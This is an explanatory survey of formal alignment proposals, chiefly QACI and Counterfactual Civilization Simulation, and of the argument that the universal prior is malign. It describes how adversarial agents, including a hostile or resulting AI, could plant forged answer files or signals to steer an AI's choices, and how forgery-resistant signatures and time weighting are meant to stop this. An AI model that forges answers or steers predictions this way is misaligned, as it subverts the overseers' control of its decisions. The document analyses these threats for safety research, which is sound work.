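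A ten-gigabyte file contains 80 billion bits, five million times as many as Hutter's estimate for the laws. A universe that never produces the file can match it only through a program that contains the whole file, and such a program has almost no weight. The expression therefore doesn't have to test whether a world has electrons or three dimensions. Any world that naturally produces Wikipedia is likely to have physics much like ours, or to contain a simulation of it.

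This only works if the weighting of programs doesn't treat the files as already known. One character in the dialogue suggests letting the programs that look for the files reuse information from the observations. Leake rejects this because a program could then print an observation with almost no penalty instead of finding it in the world.

Leake also considered replacing the fixed file with a table whose entries come from the internet when the AI looks them up. The table would still be a constant mathematically, but it would connect a powerful AI to the internet, and Leake thought the security problems probably made this unworkable.

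### Finding a string of bits in a world

Leake calls the files "blobs", meaning strings of bits with no assumed structure. *Blob location* is a method for finding such a string in a world-state and replacing it with another string of the same length. It does the job of a location program, but it also has to make the replacement that the "what if" in the question requires.

As a toy example, take a whole world-state that consists of the twelve bits 0110 1011 0010, and let the blob be 1011. Two programs are needed:

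- The extracting program $f$ reads bits 5 to 8 and returns them together with everything else, which gives 1011 and the remainder 0110 0010.
- The inserting program $g$ takes a new blob and the same remainder and rebuilds a world-state. With 0000 as the new blob, it produces 0110 0000 0010.

If you run $f$ on the new world-state, you get back 0000 and the same remainder. Leake and Persson require this for every possible blob of the same length, here all 16.

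The requirement alone doesn't stop cheating. Suppose the actual world-state is 0110 0000 0010, which doesn't contain 1011. A program could read bits 5 to 8 and flip the first, third and fourth of them, which turns 0000 into 1011. The matching $g$ flips the same bits before it writes them. This pair passes the test for all 16 blobs, but it has to contain a list of the bits to flip, which is the blob itself. That list adds only four bits in the toy world but 80 billion for a ten-gigabyte file, so the blob has to be long for the method to work.

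For a pair of programs and a world-state $\omega$ that contains the blob, the weight is

$$K(f,g)\cdot\delta(\omega)\cdot\operatorname*{average}_{b'}\left[\frac{\text{SimilarPasts}(\omega,\,g(b',\tau))}{R(f)+R(g)}\right]$$

$K(f,g)$ is larger for simpler pairs, and $\delta(\omega)$ is the weight of the world-state, including its time weight. $R$ is the running time of each program on the relevant input, so a pair that takes a thousand times as long gets a thousandth of the weight. The average is over all possible replacement blobs $b'$. The remainder, $\tau$, can be as large as necessary without penalty, since it has to hold the rest of the universe.

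SimilarPasts measures how much history the altered world-state shares with the original. It guards against an inserting program that builds a completely different world around the new blob. Leake introduces it in the dialogue because an earlier definition without it gave the two programs "perhaps too much" freedom.

Because our world doesn't store files at numbered positions, the extracting program has to work out from a raw description of physics how a particular computer's memory represents bits. Hutter's 111 bits left out this kind of code. To avoid repeating that code for every location, Leake and Persson let all the locations share information. Suppose the code for reading a laptop's memory takes 5,000 bits and each file's time and address take another 200. Finding the four files separately would take 20,800 bits, but with shared code it takes 5,800. Sharing also makes it more likely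 that a hypothesis finds the question and the answer in the same kind of place.

The answer poses an extra problem because nobody knows its contents in advance, so without an identifying mark, any string of the right length could count as an answer. The person's computer therefore attaches a *signature*, a string of $2^{31}$ bits (about 268 megabytes) calculated from the question and the answer together. Leake and Persson need this calculation to be feasible for people but infeasible for the AI and for the programs that look for the answer. Otherwise such a program could make up an answer and sign it. They suggest calculating the signature on a quantum computer and restricting the AI to classical ones.

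### Innocent mistakes and planted copies

The expression gives some weight to wrong locations as well as the right one. Leake distinguishes two kinds of error.

A *naive* mislocation occurs when a pair of programs happens to decode the blob from something irrelevant, such as random motion in a gas. Leake hopes these errors don't matter much, because the AI averages all the scores and meaningless answers shouldn't tend to favour one action over another.

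In an *adversarial* mislocation, an agent deliberately fills its future with copies of the files that are easy to find, and the copies come with answers that serve the agent's own aims. The agent might be an alien civilisation, an AI built on Earth or even the AI that QACI produces. Averaging gives much less protection here, because all the planted answers can favour the same action. (Agents inside programs might try to steer the universal prior's predictions for similar reasons.)

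Since scores lie between 0 and 1, an adversary with 1 per cent of the weight can change an action's average score by at most 0.01. But the AI chooses from an enormous number of actions, and many of them may score within 0.01 of the best, so the adversary could decide which of those the AI takes. If the action is to launch another AI, two candidate programs with almost the same score might have very different effects.

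One alternative is to pick a single location at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow only the answer from that location. An adversary with 1 per cent of the weight would have complete control 1 per cent of the time and no influence otherwise. Leake instead suggests replacing the average with a bargaining rule called Rose, which is supposed to make threats between the scoring functions less effective.

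### Preferring the closest match in time

The main defence against planted copies of an answer is to prefer the earliest copy. For each pair of programs, the method counts only the world-states with the highest weight. Because the weight falls with time, Leake expects these to be the states soonest after the question. If an AI later makes a million copies of an answer in the same format, a program that can read the original ignores the copies.

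The rule doesn't remove copies that need a different extracting program, though these copies lose weight for being late. Suppose the person answers after one week and an AI plants its own answer after ten years, or about 520 weeks. Based on timing alone, the planted answer gets about 1/270,000 as much weight as the person's. However, in the definition of simplicity that Leake and Persson suggest, a program one bit shorter gets about four times as much weight, so the AI could make up the difference by storing its answer in a format that takes nine fewer bits to describe. That doesn't seem hard for an agent that could, for instance, lay out the bits as a row of enormous blocks.

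Sharing information between the locations helps, because a new format for the answer needs its own decoding code. An adversary can avoid needing this extra code by planting all four files in the new format, and the time weights do little to stop this. The weight for the first observation file depends on the time since the beginning of the universe, and ten years is negligible compared with fourteen billion. The weights for the question and the second observation file depend on the time since the first observation file, so an adversary who creates the files seconds apart gets more weight than people who take days.

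These calculations ignore quantum branching. The weight of an individual world-state also shrinks as histories branch, which could penalise late copies much more heavily and would favour any copy made before ours, such as one made by an older civilisation that had somehow obtained the contents of the first file.

Such a civilisation might not need to know anything about us. Leake worries that aliens could fill a file with the results of quantum measurements, so that on some branch it matches ours exactly. Using a longer file doesn't help if our question file also came from quantum measurements. A random file of $n$ bits matches on only $2^{-n}$ of the branches by weight, but our own branch is then equally rare. The observation files should do better, because people are much more likely to write Wikipedia than aliens are to produce it by chance. Leake asked for help from someone who knows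 more physics.

The definition of "future" is also too loose for the defence. Leake and Persson measure how far one state lies in the future of another by running the machine from the beginning of the universe to the first state, then again from the beginning, for longer, to the second. The formula doesn't require the second state to develop from the first, so a later state on a separate branch would also count, even if the question never appeared there. The signature rules out answers to different questions, but it doesn't rule out a forged answer to the right question.

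### One program per world or one for all

The formalism gives each universe its own starting tape. Alternatively, a single program could run all universes, as Schmidhuber's does, and we would be uncertain only about where we are in its output. Leake says the mathematics is essentially the same in both versions.

The weights support this. A world with its own program of $\ell$ bits that takes $t$ steps has a weight of about $4^{-\ell}/t^2$. Now suppose that a program of $d$ bits runs all the others and gives each one a share of time equal to $2^{-\ell}$. It reaches the same state after about $2^\ell t$ steps, so the weight is

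$$4^{-d}\cdot\frac{1}{(2^\ell t)^2}=4^{-d}\cdot\frac{4^{-\ell}}{t^2}$$

This weight differs from the first only by the factor $4^{-d}$, which is the same for every world. Leake and Persson's sum already includes both versions, because some starting tapes contain a program that runs every computation.

Using a separate program for each world and using one program that runs everything can give different results under the rule about the closest match. If our world's program has 16,000 bits, the program that runs everything spends about $2^{16{,}000}$ steps on other worlds for each step it spends on ours. It therefore computes an immense amount of other worlds' history during the week between the question and the answer, and a copy in an unrelated universe could come first just because the schedule reached it sooner. With separate programs, only events in the same universe compete, so "first"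 has roughly its ordinary meaning. This is a good reason to prefer separate programs, even if the total weights are nearly the same.

### Criticisms and later statements

One reader thought the formal version had too much mathematics without enough explanation, and didn't see what the signatures were for. The dialogue addresses that complaint fairly well.

Another reader objected that the plan puts so many constraints on the AI that the AI would probably need to be strongly superintelligent before the plan worked, and preferred an AI that starts working gradually, with people increasing its abilities only as far as necessary. In the dialogue, Leake argues that the AI needs only reasonable guesses and could ask people for help with them. This is plausible for questions about what a person would write in a week, but less convincing for how much weight planted copies have across all computations,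 because people have no experience with anything similar.

Letting answers refer to the whole expression also creates a logical problem. To interpret an answer, the expression needs a function that evaluates formulas, and the person's formula may itself call QACI. A person who always replied with "one minus whatever this reply evaluates to" would create a contradiction for most values. By Tarski's theorem on truth, a sufficiently rich formal language can't define its own evaluation. A restricted language would avoid this, but then answers couldn't use everything the plan describes.

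Leake had no mathematical training, had limited confidence in the definitions of the physics and the simplicity weights, and asked readers to find mistakes in the mathematics. The list of open problems includes finding a replacement for the expensive signature and protecting the imagined week from someone launching a hostile AI during it.

A possible simplified version, QACI 2, would not use the question file as a beacon. It would identify the user as whatever interacts with the computer running the AI. This would leave fewer files to forge, but the expression would still need to find the right computer.

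Leake returned to the problem of malign hypotheses in a later post, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*. The discussion considers combining hypotheses with a geometric average, which multiplies their values instead of adding them. Leake doubted that this would remove the influence of malign hypotheses and thought it would just redistribute it. Leake also suggested that a prior often doesn't need to contain the true hypothesis. But QACI, as Leake and Persson formalised it, does need our world among its hypotheses, because the person whose answer it uses lives here.

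## Simulating our world when the laws are taken as known

Counterfactual Civilization Simulation (CCS), a plan from an online forum, takes the laws of physics as known instead of searching for them. It assumes that a discrete model describes reality perfectly, that you know both the model and the present state of the world, and that you have a computer that instantly finishes any computation that fits in finite memory. The task is to use this knowledge and the computer to save the world, above all from dangerous AI.

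The plan is to copy a group of AI safety researchers into a simulation of the distant past, where they have far more time to work, and then read out their solution. Nobody has a computer that could run this simulation, but the plan shows which problems remain once the laws are known.

### Copying a piece of the Earth

The model describes only particles, so you can't simply ask the computer for "the Earth" or "these people". CCS gets around this in six steps:

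1. Gather the researchers in a marked-off area called the vessel, with enough other people, laboratories and farms to start a civilisation.
2. Build a flag above it, a square grid of chromium and zirconium tiles whose pattern encodes data about our planet, such as the text of Wikipedia.
3. Have the computer find the flag in the model and copy everything in a fixed volume below it.
4. Run the model of the Earth back about two billion years and place the copied vessel on the surface.
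5. Run this altered world forwards until the new civilisation builds a second vessel, under a flag with a different pattern agreed beforehand.
6. Read the contents of the second vessel and follow the instructions in it.

Finding the flag takes a chain of definitions. A neutron is a point with exactly two down quarks and one up quark within a neutron's radius, and protons and atoms have similar definitions. The computer can then measure the density of each of the 118 elements wherever a tile should be, and compare it with real tiles:

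$$\text{mismatch}=\sum_{k=1}^{118}\frac{|\rho_k-\mu_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the density of element $k$ in the model, $\mu_k$ is its average density in real tiles, and $\sigma_k$ is how much it usually varies. If iron typically varies by 0.1 per cent and the model shows 0.3 per cent more than average, iron adds 3 to the mismatch. The computer searches for the place, time and orientation at which the whole grid fits best.

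The definitions ignore quantum physics and would probably fail in a realistic model. A real neutron also contains a constantly changing number of quark-antiquark pairs, so a search for exactly three quarks might find no neutrons.

Unlike QACI, CCS doesn't weigh all possible computations, so the flag only has to stand out within our universe. The author thinks a pattern of a few bytes should be more than enough. That seems right for natural coincidences, since chromium and zirconium don't form square tiles naturally. But aliens or an AI could still build a copy of the flag, and the author leaves that problem open.

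The date in step 4 is also a problem. Two billion years ago, the air probably had less than a tenth of today's oxygen, so the researchers would suffocate. They would need to arrive within roughly the last 500 million years, when the Earth already had animals.

The author would simulate only the solar system, to keep distant aliens from interfering. This might work for the forward run, but the backward run needs much more of the universe. Sunlight that left two billion years ago is now at least two billion light years away, and it must return to the Sun for the simulation to retrace the past correctly.

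During the forward run, the computer checks for radio signals. If a hundred years pass without enough photons in an agreed frequency range leaving the atmosphere, it stops and prints an error message with a few snapshots. Without this check, the researchers' civilisation might die out and another species, or a hostile AI, might eventually write the message instead.

### What remains after the laws

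CCS assumes that you know the present state of the world. A searcher who knew only the equations would still need the constants in them, the initial state, the outcomes of quantum events, and our location.

The constants are the smallest problem in simulating our world. Denef and Douglas, in *Computational complexity of the landscape I*, count 19 real numbers in the standard model, most of them known to a few decimal places. At four digits each, they take about 250 bits. That is enough precision to reproduce familiar chemistry, but a tiny error in a constant would change the weather and therefore which people were born.

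Describing the initial state could take almost no information or an enormous amount. *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (Tegmark, 1996) argues that the universe may have begun in a state so symmetrical that a short program can describe it. Quantum uncertainty gave this state microscopic fluctuations, and gravity amplified them into galaxies and planets. The wave function today is then a combination of many outcomes, or branches, with the Earth a metre further north in some than in others. Describing the whole combination takes no more information than describing the initial state and the laws, while describing any single branch takes a great deal.

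Schmidhuber's program for computing every universe is short for the same reason. In Tegmark's example, a physicist measures the spins of $n$ silver atoms, each equally likely to be up or down, and specifying the particular list of results takes $n$ bits.

Tegmark assumes the simple beginning without proving it. He also accepts that the argument fails if measurements collapse the wave function, because each random outcome would then add information to the universe as a whole. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* raises further objections, including one based on the evaporation of black holes. If Tegmark is wrong, specifying the complete state of the visible universe could take up to about $10^{122}$ bits, based on the maximum entropy used by Bao, Bousso and colleagues (2017) in *Fast Optimization Algorithms and the Cosmological Constant*.

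Hutter lists initial conditions and random noise as separate parts of a complete theory, but on Tegmark's account almost all the information is in the noise. But a searcher may not need all of it. CCS would work equally well in any branch where someone built the vessel, even if the clouds had a different shape. The searcher then needs only enough information to single out this group of branches, which could be far less than a full description of one of them.

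Hutter mentions that our location could be given by coordinates instead of by numbering stars and people. Specifying a point in the observable universe to the nearest metre and second takes roughly 330 bits, about three times the 111 bits for numbering.

| Still unknown | Rough size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 250 bits | 19 numbers to four digits |
| Initial state | From very few bits to about $10^{122}$ | Tegmark's assumption; the maximum entropy |
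| Quantum branch | One bit for each fifty-fifty outcome that matters | Tegmark's silver atoms |
| Location | 111 to 330 bits | Numbering; coordinates |

Even the 250 bits for the constants would be far too many to guess blindly. Physicists know them because they can measure them.

### Constants that are hard to find

Finding which version of a compact theory matches our world can still be slow. String theory has no adjustable constants, but it needs extra dimensions, and these can curl up in a huge number of ways. Each long-lived arrangement, called a vacuum, has its own particles, forces and cosmological constant (the energy of empty space).

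The observed cosmological constant is about $10^{-120}$ in natural units. If its values are spread evenly across the vacua, only about one vacuum in $10^{120}$ has one that small. Picking out a vacuum with the measured value would then take about 400 bits, although the value itself can be written down in perhaps 20.

Denef and Douglas studied this search in a simplified model by Bousso and Polchinski. A vacuum in the model is a list of $K$ whole numbers $N^1,\dots,N^K$, called fluxes, which measure something like magnetic fields wrapped around the extra dimensions. The cosmological constant is

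$$\Lambda=\Lambda_0+\sum_{i,j}g_{ij}N^iN^j$$

where $\Lambda_0$ is a negative starting value and the numbers $g_{ij}$ describe the geometry. Given $K$, $\Lambda_0$, the $g_{ij}$ and a target range, is there a list of fluxes for which $\Lambda$ falls within the range? Denef and Douglas proved that this yes-or-no problem is *NP-complete*. It is easy to check a proposed list, but no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

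They proved it by showing that the problem contains a version of subset sum, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. If the list is 6, 10 and 15 and the target is 16, the corresponding geometry is one in which the fluxes contribute $6(N^1)^2+10(N^2)^2+15(N^3)^2$, with $\Lambda_0$ equal to $-16$. Then $\Lambda$ is zero only if the first two fluxes are 1 or −1 and the third is 0, matching the solution $6+10=16$. In the version of subset sum used in the proof, no sum that repeats a number can equal the target, so larger fluxes never provide an extra solution. An algorithm that always found the right fluxes quickly would therefore also solve subset sum quickly.

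Denef and Douglas did not prove that finding our vacuum in string theory is hard. Their model treats the geometry as fixed, but in string theory it changes with the fluxes. NP-completeness also concerns the worst cases as $K$ grows without limit, and string theory may allow only finitely many cases. They still expect the real problem to be at least as difficult, since some geometries have 30,000 fluxes or more. For constants such as particle masses, their argument depends on an unproved conjecture by the computer scientist Miklós Ajtai.

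Partial credit for near matches helps much less in the search for a vacuum than in the search for equations. A vacuum with almost the right cosmological constant may have completely different fluxes from one that matches. A search that changes one flux at a time soon gets stuck, because changing any single flux makes the match worse.

Bao and colleagues showed that typical cases can be much easier than the worst ones. They studied an even simpler model, in which each of $n$ fields contributes one of two random energies and the total must be nearly zero. With about 407 fields, a solution probably exists. Trying all the combinations would take more than $10^{122}$ steps. The best known classical algorithm takes roughly $10^{36}$, which would require about 15 billion years on a computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps per second.

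With a billion fields, the search takes less than three hours on an ordinary workstation. The Karmarkar-Karp method repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, which amounts to giving them opposite signs. For example, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 become 6, 5, 4 and 1, then 4, 1 and 1, then 3 and 1, and finally 2. This misses the exact solution $8+7-6-5-4=0$, but with a billion numbers the remainder becomes tiny. Bao and colleagues used this method to reach a cosmological constant of about $10^{-120}$. The worst cases remain hard, and the method doesn't carry over to Bousso and Polchinski's model.

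This large saving comes from using the numbers to work out the signs, instead of only scoring complete guesses. Silva's program for integer sequences benefits from the same approach.

Someone living in the universe may be able to skip the calculation. Bao and colleagues point out that, with good enough technology, you could measure which of its two states each field is in, so $n$ measurements would identify the vacuum. Physicists who lack that technology might still be able to make predictions. Denef and Douglas imagine that, leaving aside the cosmological constant, $10^{160}$ vacua with some property and $10^{100}$ without it match our observations. If one in $10^{120}$ also has the right cosmological constant, about $10^{40}$ of the first group should fit our universe and probably none of the second, so physicists could predict the property without identifying the vacuum.

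### Starting from the big bang

Suppose the searcher has the laws, the constants and a simple initial state. Running the program up to the present might still be impossible for any computer inside our universe. *To MIRI-style folk, you can’t simulate the universe from the beginning*, a forum post, makes this objection to proposals such as QACI. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is known for mathematical work on AI safety.)

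The critic who wrote the post gives two reasons. First, a computer can't contain a complete simulation of the universe it is part of, however intelligent its designer. Second, tiny errors grow quickly in chaotic systems such as the atmosphere, so an approximate simulation soon stops matching the real history. The critic recommends that a proposal work with a patch of space and time around the user and the AI, with conditions set at its edges, instead of starting at the big bang.

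Leake first replied that the part of the universe we can still affect is supposedly much larger than the part that has affected us so far. A future quantum computer might therefore have enough room to simulate our whole past, although finding the right initial state might take exponential time. Leake also replied that an AI doesn't need an exact simulation, because it can guess what happened and improve its guesses over time.

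The critic then conceded that these proposals do not fail in the way the post had claimed, but still rejected the first reply. The critic gave the example of the air temperature 500 feet above a particular point on the ocean at the moment the apple touched Newton's head. No computer will ever determine it to five decimal places, because nobody can collect all the heat that has since spread out and trace it back. The critic was less sure about larger events, and thought it was probably possible to reconstruct people who had a significant effect on history.

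Another reply was that chaos doesn't matter to a computer that simulates the entire past exactly, because it gets every decimal place right. The critic answered that the computer would never have enough room to do this.

Leake's second reply seems to be enough for QACI, which only needs good guesses about what one person would write. The first reply combines two questions that are easier to judge separately.

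Chaos limits prediction mainly because we can't measure the initial state precisely enough. If small errors in a weather model double every two days, a forecast for a century ahead needs about 18,000 extra bits of precision, or 5,500 decimal digits. A computer could store that many digits for each quantity, but no instrument could measure them. A simulation that starts from an exactly known state avoids this problem. Tegmark adds that the wave function of the whole universe doesn't evolve chaotically, because it follows a linear equation. A simulation of the entire wave function would include our history, but also every other branch.

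Computing capacity is a bigger problem for Leake. Bao and colleagues list several ways to estimate how many elementary operations our universe could have performed. All but one give about $10^{122}$, including one based on a limit that applies to any universe with our cosmological constant, however long it lasts. If our past actually used that much computation, the future has no obvious spare capacity to repeat it exactly. An exact simulation would be possible only if our past used much less than its capacity or if there is a shortcut for computing it.

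### Can a universe contain itself?

Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proves that logic alone doesn't rule out a computer simulating the universe around it. The critic treats such a simulation as impossible.

The proof needs two conditions on a universe. A Turing machine must be able to reproduce how the universe changes over time, and the universe must be able to contain a physical version of any Turing machine, given suitable initial conditions. If one universe meets the first condition and another meets the second, the second can simulate the first. A universe that meets both can simulate itself, a result Wolpert calls the *self-simulation lemma*.

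Wolpert uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to show that a program can simulate the universe in which it is running. The theorem says that for any computable way of turning one program into another, some program behaves like its own transformed version. If the transformation turns a program $p$ into a simulation of a universe whose computer is loaded with $p$, then the theorem guarantees a program that simulates its own universe. That simulation includes the computer, the program running on it, a simulation of that program, and so on forever. But the program doesn't have to store infinitely many copies of itself, just as a program can print its own text without containing an endless list of quotations.

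The size of the computer isn't necessarily an obstacle either, because Wolpert allows it to add memory as it runs. It might finish calculating the state of the world at noon much later, when it has more memory. This supports Leake's comparison with the Game of Life, where a pattern with enough free space in its future could build an exact simulation of its past.

Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets these conditions, and he doesn't investigate whether the known laws of physics allow self-simulation. If $10^{122}$ really is a permanent limit, the part of the universe we can reach can't run every Turing machine, because some need more memory than that. The critic could therefore be right about our universe, but the reason would be its physics rather than a contradiction in self-simulation.

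Rice's theorem rules out a general test for programs that resemble known physics, and it also applies to simulations that take the laws as known. Wolpert uses it to show that many mathematical questions about whether one universe simulates another are undecidable.

### The people inside

CCS would copy real people into a world that they can't leave. They might build a civilisation that lasts thousands of years, but the plan stops the simulation as soon as their answer appears. The author suggests that they could include scans of their brains in the second vessel so that they could join us, but this would help only those who were scanned. If the radio signals stop, the computer shuts down the simulation, even if people without a transmitter are still living there.

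Whether this would harm anyone depends partly on whether simulated people are conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that they could be. If someone's neurons were replaced one at a time with chips that do the same job, he argues, the person would behave as before and keep reporting the same experiences, so it would be strange if those experiences had faded. John Searle, also a philosopher, argues that simulating a mind doesn't create one, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. On Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness even when it simulates a brain perfectly.

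Wolpert concludes that in a self-simulation the person outside and the person inside are both you, and that it is meaningless to ask which one is real. But his formalism doesn't distinguish real from simulated universes, so this result can't show that Searle or Tononi is wrong.

Even if simulated people are conscious, it is unclear whether running their world adds anything of moral importance. On one view, running the same painful life twice doubles the suffering, while on another, an exact repeat adds nothing because the experience has already happened. Wolpert mentions Tegmark's later theory that every mathematical structure exists. Someone who accepts this theory could argue that the simulated people exist whether or not anyone runs the program, and that the computer only lets us see them.

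UDASSA, a theory that assigns a measure to each moment of experience, suggests an intermediate position. Simulating a world gives its inhabitants an extra description, as data in a particular computer in our universe. If this description is ten bits longer than the shortest direct description of their world, the simulation increases their measure by about a thousandth. If it is ten bits shorter, their measure becomes about a thousand times larger.

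The backward run in CCS is a difficult case for all these views. Before it reaches the ancient Earth, the computer calculates all of human history in reverse, including every war and famine. If exact repeats count and the direction of the calculation doesn't matter, this step alone might double all the suffering there has ever been. If repeats don't count, the step adds nothing to that total, but the new lives that follow still matter.

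Search methods also simulate the same lives more than once. FAST, Schmidhuber's method for running all programs, restarts every program in each phase. Once a world has produced people who suffer, those people live through the same events again in every later phase. A version that saved its progress would avoid the repeats but would need much more memory.

A physics-based ordering could make the moral problem worse, because the worlds it prioritises are the ones most likely to contain people and animals. In the earlier 1,000-bit example, plain search spends only one part in $2^{700}$ of its time on worlds with known physics, while the search built on known physics spends all of its time on them. For the same total computing time, the physics-based search therefore spends far more on worlds that might be inhabited.

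The difference disappears if both searches continue until they find the wanted world, because both then spend the same time on worlds with known physics. Plain search runs for about $2^{1000}$ times the wanted program's running time. It spends one part in $2^{700}$ of that on worlds with known physics, which is about $2^{300}$ times the program's running time, as much as the physics-based search uses in total. Plain search also runs a vast number of other worlds, some of which may have inhabitants.

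Leake's suggestion of using guesses would partly avoid this problem, since a rough estimate of what someone would write needn't involve simulating a person. But the risk grows as the guesses improve, because a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be conscious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulated minds "mind crime".

A searcher could also reject many candidate worlds before life appears in them. The cosmic background radiation dates from about 380,000 years after the big bang, so a searcher could compare it with a simulation before any planets form. But a searcher using a file such as Wikipedia to recognise our world has to run the simulation until there are people to write it.

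## Agents inside programs who try to steer predictions

A forecaster can also use the universal prior, for example to predict the next bit of a camera's recording. The forecaster keeps the programs whose output matches the recording so far, then compares the total weight of those that continue with 1 to the total weight of those that continue with 0. No computer can do this exactly, because some programs never stop, but many theorists treat it as the ideal way to learn from data.

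Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that this ideal is vulnerable to attack. Some short programs contain whole universes, some of which may contain intelligent agents. These agents could make their universe's output match the forecaster's data for a while and then mislead the forecaster. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in full; "Solomonoff prior" is another name for the universal prior. The planted copies that worried Leake in QACI are a version of the same attack.

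### From short programs to false predictions

Xu starts with an invented programming language that works like Python, except that you have to type every letter of code ten times. Python has a command, exec, that runs a piece of text as code. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is therefore to type exec with each letter repeated ten times, then put ordinary Python in quotation marks after it. If the language had a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass that feature.

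A forecaster who wants to predict what a person will type next could face a similar problem. One program simulates the person's room, and another simulates our universe from the beginning and finds the person in it. A third simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and prints whatever they choose to report. If the other universe is simple enough, the third program could be the shortest.

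The argument needs eight premises:

1. The universal prior weights programs by length alone, so a short program loses nothing by simulating a universe for an enormous time.
2. In some universes with short programs, agents with goals evolve and gain control of much of their surroundings.
3. Some of these agents discover that their universe has a short program, and infer that forecasters elsewhere may be giving weight to its output.
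4. Some of them want to influence other universes.
5. They can control a part of their world that a short program might read out.
6. They can work out who uses the universal prior for important decisions, and reproduce the data those forecasters see.
7. Describing the agents' world and its output takes fewer bits than describing the forecaster's world and data source, or at least not many more.
8. The forecaster acts on a false prediction before anyone can correct it.

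To illustrate the fifth premise, Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could control this output by moving the iron. The program is too long to have much weight, but agents who understood their own physics could look for shorter ones.

A program that predicts correctly and then starts to mislead needn't be longer than one that always predicts correctly. The program contains only the laws of a universe and a rule for reading predictions from it, and the agents inside that universe decide to mislead.

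### What each explanation costs

We can compare the two explanations using earlier figures. Hutter's optimistic estimate for the laws of physics is 16,000 bits. Picking out one person takes 111 bits, and the code for reading a computer's memory takes 5,000 bits in the invented QACI example. If the initial state adds almost nothing, specifying our world and its data source takes 21,111 bits. The data also include random quantum outcomes, but the agents would have to guess those too, so the outcomes add the same amount to both explanations.

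Xu uses the Game of Life as the agents' world. In the most favourable language, its rules take about 4 bytes. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might fit in an 8-by-8 square, which is 8 bytes, and an instruction to read one cell at long intervals might take 2. The total is 14 bytes, or 112 bits, although Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. The starting pattern is the most doubtful part of the estimate, because a pattern of 10 cells can grow forever, but nobody has shown that one small enough to fit in an 8-by-8 square can lead to life.

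The agents must also decide to try. If they do so with a probability of 1 per cent, that adds 7 bits.

Finally, they have to choose whose data to imitate, since they can't tell which forecaster is reading their output. If they chose among all data sources in proportion to the sources' weight in the prior, choosing ours would take the full 21,111 bits. But they can ignore any source that isn't used for important decisions. If the sources that are used for important decisions hold only a fraction $2^{-S}$ of the total weight, ignoring the rest reduces the number of bits needed by $S$. This reduction is known in this debate as the *anthropic update*.

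| What has to be specified | Our world, read directly | The agents' world |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 16,000 bits | 96 bits |
| What to read | 5,111 bits | 16 bits |
| The decision to try | – | 7 bits |
| Whose data to imitate | – | $21{,}111-S$ bits |
| Total | 21,111 bits | $21{,}230-S$ bits |

The agents' explanation is shorter if $S$ is more than 119. In general, let $W$ and $L$ be the lengths of our world program and location program, $A$ the length of the agents' world program, $C$ the cost of their output channel and $m$ the cost of their decision to try. The agents come out ahead if

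$$A+C+m+(W+L-S)\;<\;W+L,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad A+C+m<S$$

The complexity of our own world cancels out. The agents' influence therefore depends on whether describing their world takes fewer bits than the rule "look only where someone is making an important decision" saves in specifying where to look.

Nobody has a good estimate of $S$. Xu guesses that between one forecaster in a million and one in a billion uses a language in which the agents' own world has an especially short description, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these guesses give only 30 to 40 bits. That would be enough if the agents' side takes as few as 20 to 30 bits, which Christiano thinks is possible, but not if it takes 119.

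However, these fractions only compare forecasters with one another. Most places in a universe contain no forecaster, and a program that reads data from a random place is likely to read from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Counting those places could raise $S$ to hundreds or thousands of bits.

Xu also estimates that a forecaster knows at least a megabyte, or 8 million bits, about the situation. If our own data source takes only 21,111 bits, the agents have much less room than this estimate suggests. That source alone has $2^{-21{,}111}$ of the weight, so $S$ can't be anywhere near 8 million bits. Most of the megabyte must then consist of details that both explanations have to match.

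### Finding the output

A critic of Christiano objected, in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, that the agents could never find their own output channel. The objection uses a machine that computes the universe on one set of tapes and prints its output on another. Nothing inside the universe depends on the output tape, so its inhabitants can't learn anything about it, and a striking location in their world is no more likely to be read than any other. If the machine has 80 output instructions and each could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing", there are $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty.

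The critic added that agents who believe someone is running their world to make predictions have good reason to behave normally, because their output must have been right so far and a deliberate error might end the simulation.

Christiano replied that a camera on Earth has the same difficulty, since the people who built it also knew nothing about the machine. In the Game of Life, for example, a hard drive would be a complicated, moving arrangement of cells, and a program would need a lot of extra code to read the data on it. Agents who know the physics can make signals that are much easier to read. They could arrange matter in star-sized clumps, control the highest-energy events in their universe, build a quadrillion cameras, or do all three at once. He challenged the critic to find a rule for reading a camera that is simpler than every rule the agents could exploit.

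Christiano seems right about this. The agents don't have to know which rule applies, as long as the rules that would read their signals have more combined weight than the rules that would read the camera. But he conceded that the agents have the disadvantage of living later in history than the camera, in a world with many more interesting things for a program to read.

### Agents who share our physics

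Since the complexity of our own laws cancels out, a physics-based ordering protects the forecaster less than you might expect. Suppose the forecaster builds all 16,000 bits of known physics into the machine and reserves 1/1,024 of the weight for other programs. Our world then takes only 5,111 bits. The Game of Life agents' world takes 10 more bits than before, but imitating us takes 16,000 fewer if they choose whom to imitate using the new weights. They now need $S$ to exceed 129 instead of 119. Agents who can simulate us well enough to reproduce our data could presumably also see which ordering we use.

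Reserving a smaller share would penalise these agents more. A share of $2^{-1000}$ would impose a 1,000-bit penalty, but the forecaster would then ignore unfamiliar worlds almost as completely as under a hard restriction.

Agents in another universe with our physics don't pay even the 10 bits. Wei Dai, a researcher quoted by Wyeth (2025) in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, compares the two explanations like this:

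$$\text{our planet: } K(\text{laws})+K(\text{our start})+K(\text{our location})$$
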